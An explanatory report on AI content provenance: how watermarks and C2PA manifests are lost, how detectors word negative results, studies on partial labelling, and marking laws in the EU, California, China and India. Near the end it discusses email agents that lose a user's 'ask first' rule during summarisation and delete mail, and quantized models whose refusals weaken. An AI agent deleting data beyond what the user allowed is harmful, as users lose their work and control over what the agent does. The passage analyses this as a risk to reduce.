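The survival rate, s, also depends on how a particular copy reached the checker. A screenshot never keeps a manifest, so s is zero and finding no manifest in one is no evidence about the image's origin. For a file straight from the tool that made it, s is close to 1, so OpenAI advises people to check the original exported file where they can.

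A real photograph can sometimes carry OpenAI's mark. The mark shows that OpenAI's tools processed the file, and someone may have uploaded the photograph for retouching. This weakens a mark as evidence that an image is AI-generated much more than it weakens a missing mark as evidence that an image is real.

Text detectors miss many watermarks even before anyone rewrites the text. OpenAI tested textGrain, the watermark it adds to ChatGPT's text in the EU, in 24 languages. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector found 69% of marked texts in Spanish and 42% in Romanian. OpenAI later strengthened the mark for languages where detection was weaker. At those earlier rates, if 30% of the texts someone checks were marked, a text that tested negative would still have a 12% chance of being marked in Spanish and a 20% chance in Romanian.

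### How detection tools word a negative result

Google AI may have created or edited an image or video even if Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, because the watermark may be undetectable after many alterations. Google acknowledges this on its help page, but also states there, too confidently, that if Gemini finds no watermark, the content "wasn't created or edited by Google AI". Gemini does have an "unclear" result, for instance for very simple pictures or tiny edits.

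According to Google, Gemini also adds its own reasoning about the file after it looks for the watermark. In TechRadar's *You can now ask the Gemini app if an image was made*, a reviewer uploaded a ChatGPT picture at a time when such pictures had no SynthID mark, and Gemini could offer only its best estimate. A user could easily mistake that estimate for a test result.

OpenAI's public checker can report that it found "no supported signal". The company's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the tool would not give a definite conclusion in that case.

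OpenAI's *Content provenance* describes the version for developers, whose main result for a manifest is either "detected" or "not_detected". "Not_detected" covers a missing manifest, a broken one and a valid one from another company, so a picture with a valid signed statement that Adobe's AI made it would get that result. A separate field gives the manifest's state, but a developer who stores only the main result can't tell these cases apart. The tool leaves out checks that don't apply, such as a manifest check on an audio file, so developers can't confuse "not checked" with "nothing found".

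C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains that "No Content Credentials found" means that the file did not come from a conforming tool or that handling stripped its credentials.

### Does partial labelling make unlabelled fakes more believable?

People scrolling through a feed see only whether a platform has put a label on a post. Several researchers worry that labelling some AI pictures makes the others more convincing. The argument has four steps:

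1. Some pictures in the feed have an AI label.
2. Viewers infer that the platform checks pictures and labels the AI-made ones.
3. They conclude that a picture without a label has passed the check.
4. They therefore believe an unlabelled fake more than they would in a feed with no labels.

Step 3 is wrong because handling can remove a mark before a platform checks for it. Some extra trust in unmarked images is still justified. In the first example above, real photographs make up 70% of all images and 73.5% of unmarked ones. A viewer who trusts unmarked images that much more is right on average, although 252 of them are fake. The harm comes from trusting them more than the labelling justifies, or from assuming that a picture not made by AI must illustrate a true claim.

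In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found a similar "implied truth effect" for fact-checking warnings on headlines. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested the idea on pictures. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with AI pictures and six with news photographs, and asked whether each event had happened. One group saw no labels. The others saw the label "AI-generated" or "Misleading" on three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random. The table shows how the labels changed ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

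| Pictures | Change in perceived authenticity | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| AI pictures with a label | −0.09 | Yes |
| All pictures without a label | +0.019 | Yes |
| Real photographs | +0.024 | Yes |
| AI pictures without a label | +0.011 | No |

The labels lowered the ratings of labelled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised those of unlabelled pictures by 0.057, about a fifth as much. In Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, the increase was about a third as large as the decrease.

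Step 4 depends on the last row of the table, where the evidence is weak. The gain for unlabelled fakes could be due to chance, and the study was too small to show whether it differs from the gain for photographs.

The overall gain in trust was also small compared with what the labels justified. Half of all the pictures were real, compared with two thirds of the nine without a label. Someone who knew only these proportions would have raised their trust by 17 points, while participants raised theirs by about two. The comparison is rough, because participants didn't know the proportions and could also judge each picture by what it showed. Still, it doesn't suggest that people were reading too much into a missing label. Pawelczyk and colleagues reply that labelling will stay incomplete on real platforms, where even a small increase in belief could add up to a serious harm.

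*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* supports the effect with larger samples. In its two survey experiments, with 11,044 people in total, partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. The labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts with AI pictures, even when the posts were true.

Even if all AI content were labelled, a false claim could still accompany a real photograph. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 posts, six for each combination of AI or human-made picture and true or false claim. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw some wrong labels.

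People rejected false claims beside AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the pictures had labels and 82.1% when they did not. But the two groups that saw labels believed more false claims beside human-made pictures, and fewer true claims beside AI pictures, than the group without labels. Although the labels were meant to help people tell true claims from false ones, the groups that saw them did slightly worse overall, scoring 0.41 on d′, a measure of that ability, compared with 0.47 without labels. For someone with no leaning towards either answer, that is a fall from about 59% correct to 58%, and it is only just statistically significant.

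### Evidence against the argument, and possible remedies

Some experiments found that labels hardly affect belief. In two experiments reported in *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images changed people's views of who or what had made them, but not whether people thought the images were true. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between messages labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written or not labelled. If a label doesn't reduce belief, it is less clear why its absence would increase belief. The Debrief's *AI-generated content* describes a study of science posts in which AI labels made misinformation more credible and correct information less so.

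Viewers also doubt real pictures. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was synthetic even though it had no AI label, and those who believed they had seen an AI image rated the outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower.

The effect on unlabelled pictures is probably real but small, and it matters most where labels are common enough for people to rely on them. Telling people that labelling is incomplete may not remove the effect, since according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the implied truth effect survives an explanation of the labelling policy. Pennycook and colleagues largely removed it by adding "Verified" labels to some true headlines. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest a "Human-made"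 label for pictures, but somebody would have to establish that a picture is human-made, and very few photographs carry a camera's signature.

### Licences, opt-outs and standing rules

A missing licence does not make a model free to use. No court has settled whether copyright protects model weights, but if it does, a user without a licence has no permission to copy them and so may have fewer rights than under a restrictive licence. The missing licence may simply be listed with the model from which this one was derived.

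If a crawler finds a copy of the museum's pamphlet on a forum with no opt-out, the missing opt-out shows only what the forum allows. Likewise, a quantized model's answer to a dangerous question is no evidence that the question is harmless, since quantizing may have weakened the model's refusals.

An agent does not have permission to do something just because it sees no rule against it. Suppose half of the people whose agents manage their email tell them to ask before deleting, and summaries keep that rule a quarter of the time, as in Wang and colleagues' inbox test. Of 1,000 agents, 500 receive the rule and 375 of those lose it. The other 500 never receive one, so 875 agents see no rule, and 43% of them work for someone who told them to ask first. Many of the users who gave no rule might also have objected if they had thought about the agent deleting email.

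### Proceeding or stopping to ask

Software that finds no signal can carry on or stop and ask. Stopping is worthwhile when

p × H > C

where p is the chance that acting would break a lost rule, H is the cost of breaking it and C is the cost of asking. With p at 43%, a question that takes ten seconds and an hour's work to restore the deleted messages, proceeding costs an average of 26 minutes. The agent should clearly ask.

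However, the agent should ask once about the whole batch. Approving 460 emails one at a time, at five seconds each, takes 38 minutes. Most people would soon start approving them without reading, so their approval might not reflect a real decision.

An agent that deletes only with a recorded permission is safer than one that deletes unless it finds a ban. If a summary drops the permission, the agent asks again and the user loses ten seconds, whereas dropping a ban may lead the agent to delete the inbox.

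A social platform can't reasonably block content for lacking a manifest, because manifests are still so rare online that it would block nearly everything. C2PA's deployment guidance advises people to treat content with missing credentials "cautiously", which currently means being cautious about almost every picture online. The advice makes more sense for a newsroom whose own photographers all use cameras that sign their images, because a missing manifest is unusual there and calling the photographer takes a few minutes.

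C2PA validators mostly proceed when a check gets no response. Under the May 2025 specification, if the server that lists revoked certificates doesn't respond, the validator records a note and continues. If the server responds that the certificate is revoked or that its status is unknown, the validator reports a failure. Continuing without a response keeps a server outage from invalidating many signed pictures at once, but it also lets a picture signed with a stolen key pass when the server is down or somebody blocks the connection.

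The specification suggests more prominent warnings in editing tools, so that a creator can decide whether to use a picture with a flawed history. A warning at that stage interrupts only the creator, while the same warning after publication would interrupt every reader.

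## Laws that require signals to be kept

If everyone who handled a picture had to keep its marks, a missing mark would be better evidence that the picture is real. Lawmakers have begun to require this, almost entirely for AI marks on pictures, video, sound and text. The four duties in their rules are to attach a signal, to make it robust, not to remove it, and to show it to people.

Routine processing can erase a mark even if companies meet all of these duties except the duty not to remove it. The table shows who has each duty.

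| Duty | European Union | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attach a signal | Makers of generative AI | Makers of generative AI; camera makers from 2028 | AI generation services | Services where people make or share synthetic media |
| Make it robust | Makers, as far as technically feasible | Makers, as far as technically feasible | Watermarks encouraged | The same services, as far as technically feasible |
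| Don't remove it | Signatories of a voluntary code, in their own AI tools | Large platforms from 2027 | Everyone, if the removal is malicious | The same services |
| Show it | Organisations that publish deepfakes and some AI text | Large platforms from 2027 | Platforms | The same services |

### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, the companies that develop generative AI systems, to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. Deployers, the organisations that use such systems, must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text about matters of public interest. Grosereanu (2026) explains in *Firmele nu trebuie să eticheteze orice text făcut cu AI*, a report on the Commission's July guidelines, that deployers don't have to label everything.

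A later amendment in the Digital Omnibus package gave providers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems already on the market. The marking duty has therefore covered most of today's generators for only a few days, so tests from earlier in the year don't show its effect.

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can comply with Article 50. The Code is voluntary and adds no duties beyond that article, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page of the same title. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show its compliance in some other way.

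For images, sound and video, the Code generally requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because neither is good enough alone. IPTC believes C2PA is the only technology that meets the Code's description of signed metadata. Storing fingerprints or logs, which could restore a stripped record, is optional. The first draft required it "where necessary", according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Freshfields.

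The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) explains that marks must also withstand typical processing, such as screenshots, and attempts to remove them. Only the watermark can withstand screenshots.

The Code requires only a watermark for plain text, which has no place for metadata, and only if the text is longer than 200 tokens. Most emails and social media posts are shorter than that. Longer texts are also poorly protected, since paraphrasing and translation greatly weaken the watermark.

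Under the Code, signatories will keep existing metadata marks on content that users put into their AI systems, only where this is technically feasible and open standards make the marks recognisable. They must also forbid users to strip marks intentionally. If someone uploads a marked Adobe picture to ChatGPT for retouching, OpenAI should therefore preserve the mark. The rule doesn't apply to a newspaper's resizing software, because that software doesn't generate anything.

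The Code only encourages platforms to preserve the metadata of uploaded content. This is its biggest weakness, since manifests disappeared on platforms in the Washington Post's test. Slaughter and May also point out that it's unclear who is liable if a robust mark is lost and an unlabelled deepfake spreads. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, but it's unclear whether a regulator would treat discarded manifests as such a risk.

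The Code's rules for visible labels may help with screenshots. Under these rules, deployers should normally put the label in the content itself, where people can see it without clicking. An icon in the corner of a picture survives a screenshot unless someone crops out that corner.

### Who has signed the EU Code

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the Code, according to the European Commission (2026), which has assessed it as adequate for showing compliance. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labelling, so 56 had signed both. Signatories to the marking section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Synthesia. Signatories to the labelling section include Getty Images, Lufthansa, Iberdrola, the European Court of Auditors and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites.

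Amazon, Apple, xAI, Midjourney and TikTok are not on the list of signatories. Black Forest Labs is a useful signatory because it publishes image models that people can run themselves, and the Code encourages model developers to build marking into the model.

Meta's policy chief for Europe presented the signing as a continuation of the labelling that Meta began planning in 2024 (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). But Meta signed only the marking section, as a maker of AI tools, so its signature doesn't oblige Instagram to keep the manifest on a picture that a user uploads.

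Signatories also have to make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. They can, for example, use a shared detector or put a public marker in the content that identifies the right detector. This would help people who now have to check content with one company's tool after another.

### California

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. The chairs of the EU working group on marking called the two sets of rules aligned, in a statement published in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). The marking rules are broadly aligned, though California's leave out text. The rules on removal differ sharply, because California has a binding rule for platforms.

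Legislators have amended the Act three times. A 2025 bill, AB 853, added duties for platforms, sites that host models, and camera makers. On 30 September 2026 the governor signed two more bills, SB 1000 and AB 2713.

SB 1000 covers the makers of AI systems. The Act originally applied only to makers with over a million monthly users, but it now covers any generator publicly accessible in California (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). Each maker must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio that either gives the maker's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier, or links to a permanent web page with these details.

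The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" to the extent technically feasible, according to the bill's text on CalMatters (2026). Metadata alone doesn't meet that standard. A good watermark might, but the Act sets no test, such as a list of edits the mark must survive.

The Act lists "minor modifications", including resizing, cropping and changing the file format, and excuses an AI tool from adding a mark when the tool has made only those changes. A legislator who wanted a robustness test could require marks to survive nearly the same list of routine changes.

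Senator Becker, who wrote the bill, notes in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) that some marking methods don't withstand compression or file conversion. Becker also worried that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, the effect discussed in the previous section. SB 1000 dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label.

### What platforms must do from 2027

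From 1 January 2027, California will require social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users to check the content they distribute for provenance data. This data is information about a file's origin and edits. The services will also have to show users whether it identifies the content as AI-made or captured by a camera.

Platforms must not "knowingly strip" system provenance data or digital signatures, as far as technically feasible. System provenance data can't reasonably be linked to a particular user (the name of the AI tool is one example), so a platform can still delete a photograph's GPS position. Signatures are harder to handle because the Act defines them as identifying the user or entity behind a statement, and the ban has no exception for photographers who sign under their own names.

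The rule doesn't cover smaller platforms, most news sites or the makers of ordinary editing software. It also doesn't stop users from taking screenshots.

AB 2713 changed the platform rules before they took effect. According to the bill history on CalMatters (2026), it began as a minor change to court procedure, and a later version would have raised the Act's civil penalty from $5,000 to $5,500. The legislature then took up copyright owners' complaint that AB 853 would encourage piracy, because it let platforms meet one of their duties by allowing users to download content with its provenance data attached. The final law lets platforms offer the data alone, in a format that people can't easily attach to other content.

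AB 853 banned stripping signals from content "uploaded or distributed on" a platform. AB 2713 extended the ban to downloads, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a change that got less attention but matters most for silent loss. In IPTC's test, LinkedIn showed a label, but the displayed picture had no manifest. From January, a large platform that removes manifests this way will need a good explanation. The law also exempts marks that don't follow, or work with, widely adopted specifications, so a company's private watermark may get no protection.

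### "Knowingly" and "technically feasible"

The Act defines neither term. A court could decide that a platform strips data knowingly if its engineers know that the upload software deletes manifests in general, a standard most platforms would have met for years. Or the court could require the platform to know that a particular file had a manifest.

The second reading would reward platforms for not checking files for provenance data, but the duty to detect that data largely prevents this. A platform that checks every file will usually know which ones have a manifest before it re-encodes them. It could still say that it didn't know what it was deleting if its software failed to recognise a mark. Pinterest's software, for example, couldn't interpret Google's version of C2PA data when Indicator tested it.

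A platform also seems to have only a weak argument that shrinking a picture makes it infeasible to keep the manifest. Although the old hash no longer matches, the platform can sign a new manifest that includes the old one. Signing costs money, but the ban makes an exception only for what is technically infeasible. The Act's original marking duty for AI companies applied only where it was "technically feasible and reasonable", so a court could conclude that legislators left "reasonable" out of the ban on purpose.

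It is less clear whether a platform complies if it copies the old manifest into the new file without signing again. The platform hasn't stripped the data, but the manifest would no longer match the file, so most readers would never see the AI mark.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted only days, a platform that broke the rule all year would owe about $1.8 million, which a very large company might accept as an operating cost. If every stripped file counted as a violation, the total would be far larger. Only public lawyers, such as the Attorney General or a city attorney, can sue.

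### Sites that host models

From the same date, a site that offers model weights or source code for download may not knowingly make available a generative AI system that doesn't place the required marks. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) reproduces the rule. It would apply to Hugging Face, because Californians can download models there.

This may be the most far-reaching part of the Act. Many open image models add their watermark in a separate step after generation, so the weights alone produce unmarked images. Hugging Face might have to remove such a model after a complaint unless the uploader includes the marking code. SB 1000 widened the problem by removing the million-user threshold, so the Act now covers even a hobbyist's fine-tuned image generator. Text models are probably unaffected because the marking duty doesn't cover text.

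SB 1000 also changed what happens when a company licenses its generator and the licensee's version stops adding marks. Under the earlier rule, the company had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The company now has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee, who then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it.

This applies whether or not the licensee meant to disable the mark, so it could cover a watermark lost in fine-tuning. But the company has no duty to monitor its licensees and only has to act against those it can identify. The developer of an open model usually doesn't know who has modified it.

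### China and India

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, require AI services to put visible labels on certain content and a hidden label in the file's metadata. They also encourage watermarks. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and, if they find a hidden label, tell viewers that the content is AI-made. If they find none, but the user declares the content AI-made or the platform detects signs of AI, the platform must label it as possibly or apparently AI-made.

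China's ban on removing labels applies to every organisation and person, including those who provide tools for removing them, but it covers only malicious deletion, alteration, forgery or concealment. A website whose image software drops metadata to save space has no malicious purpose, so the ban probably doesn't cover most routine processing. The platform rules partly make up for this, because a platform that identifies AI content has to write its own details into the file's metadata. The next platform could then find a label even if the first one had lost the original.

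India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services where people make or share synthetic media must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata or a similar record, as far as technically feasible. They must also not enable anyone to change, suppress or remove the label or the metadata.

The Indian ban is, on paper, the strictest of the four because it doesn't depend on malice or knowledge. A platform whose upload software deletes metadata could break it without anyone intending or noticing the loss. The word "enable" is the ban's weak point, since any service that lets people download a picture enables them to edit it elsewhere. India, like California, doesn't treat routine edits such as compression as creating synthetic media. Compressing a real photograph therefore doesn't require an AI label, but this exception shouldn't excuse a platform that loses the label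 of an AI picture.

### Can a law make an open network keep marks?

RAND, an American research institute, argued in June 2026 that an open network will not preserve marks consistently. Plenty of evidence supports this, and no regulator can supervise every program that handles a file.

But a law doesn't need to ensure consistent preservation. Most people see pictures on a few very large platforms, and those companies decide whether their software keeps manifests. When a picture goes straight from an AI tool to a platform to a viewer, the manifest is likely to disappear only at the platform. A rule requiring platforms to keep manifests could raise the share that survive this path from almost nothing to nearly 100%, though it would not help with screenshots of screenshots.

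Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 300 of 1,000 images are AI-made and their makers mark 240 of them. If legal duties raised the share of marks that survive from 20% to 60%, people could recognise 144 AI images instead of 48. An unmarked image would still have an 18% chance of being AI-made, down from 26.5%, so a missing mark would remain weak evidence that an image was not AI-made.

Without a legal duty, a platform has little commercial reason to be the first to pay for preserving manifests, because doing so mostly helps readers who see the picture later on other platforms. If the law requires all the largest platforms to preserve them, none of them is at a disadvantage. California's rule may also help people elsewhere, since running one upload system worldwide is probably cheaper than running a separate one for Californians.

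RAND's objection is stronger against the EU's approach, which puts nearly all the binding duties on AI companies and relies on platforms' goodwill. Even very robust watermarks can't fully replace the manifests that platforms delete. The most useful change would be to require platforms to do what the Code now only encourages. The first real evidence on whether such a requirement works should come from California in 2027, if somebody repeats the Washington Post's upload test.

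### Signals that these laws don't protect

All four sets of rules protect AI marks, but none covers the other safety signals that routine processing removes. Nobody has to copy a model card's warnings over to a quantized version. Only copyright or contract protects a usage restriction, and these may not bind a later user who never saw it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models, but it exempts most openly licensed models, which are the ones that third parties quantize and re-upload.

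Labels on training data have slightly more protection in the United States, where publishers are suing over removed copyright information. The law they are suing under doesn't protect a canary string or a curator's warning that a pamphlet is propaganda. No rule in this group requires someone who fine-tunes or quantizes a model to check that it still refuses dangerous requests.

The law does not protect an agent's standing rules in this way either. If an agent loses an instruction during compaction and deletes a user's email, the user might be able to sue under ordinary contract or consumer law, but those laws do not require the developer to keep the instruction in the agent's working text or to warn the user that it is gone.
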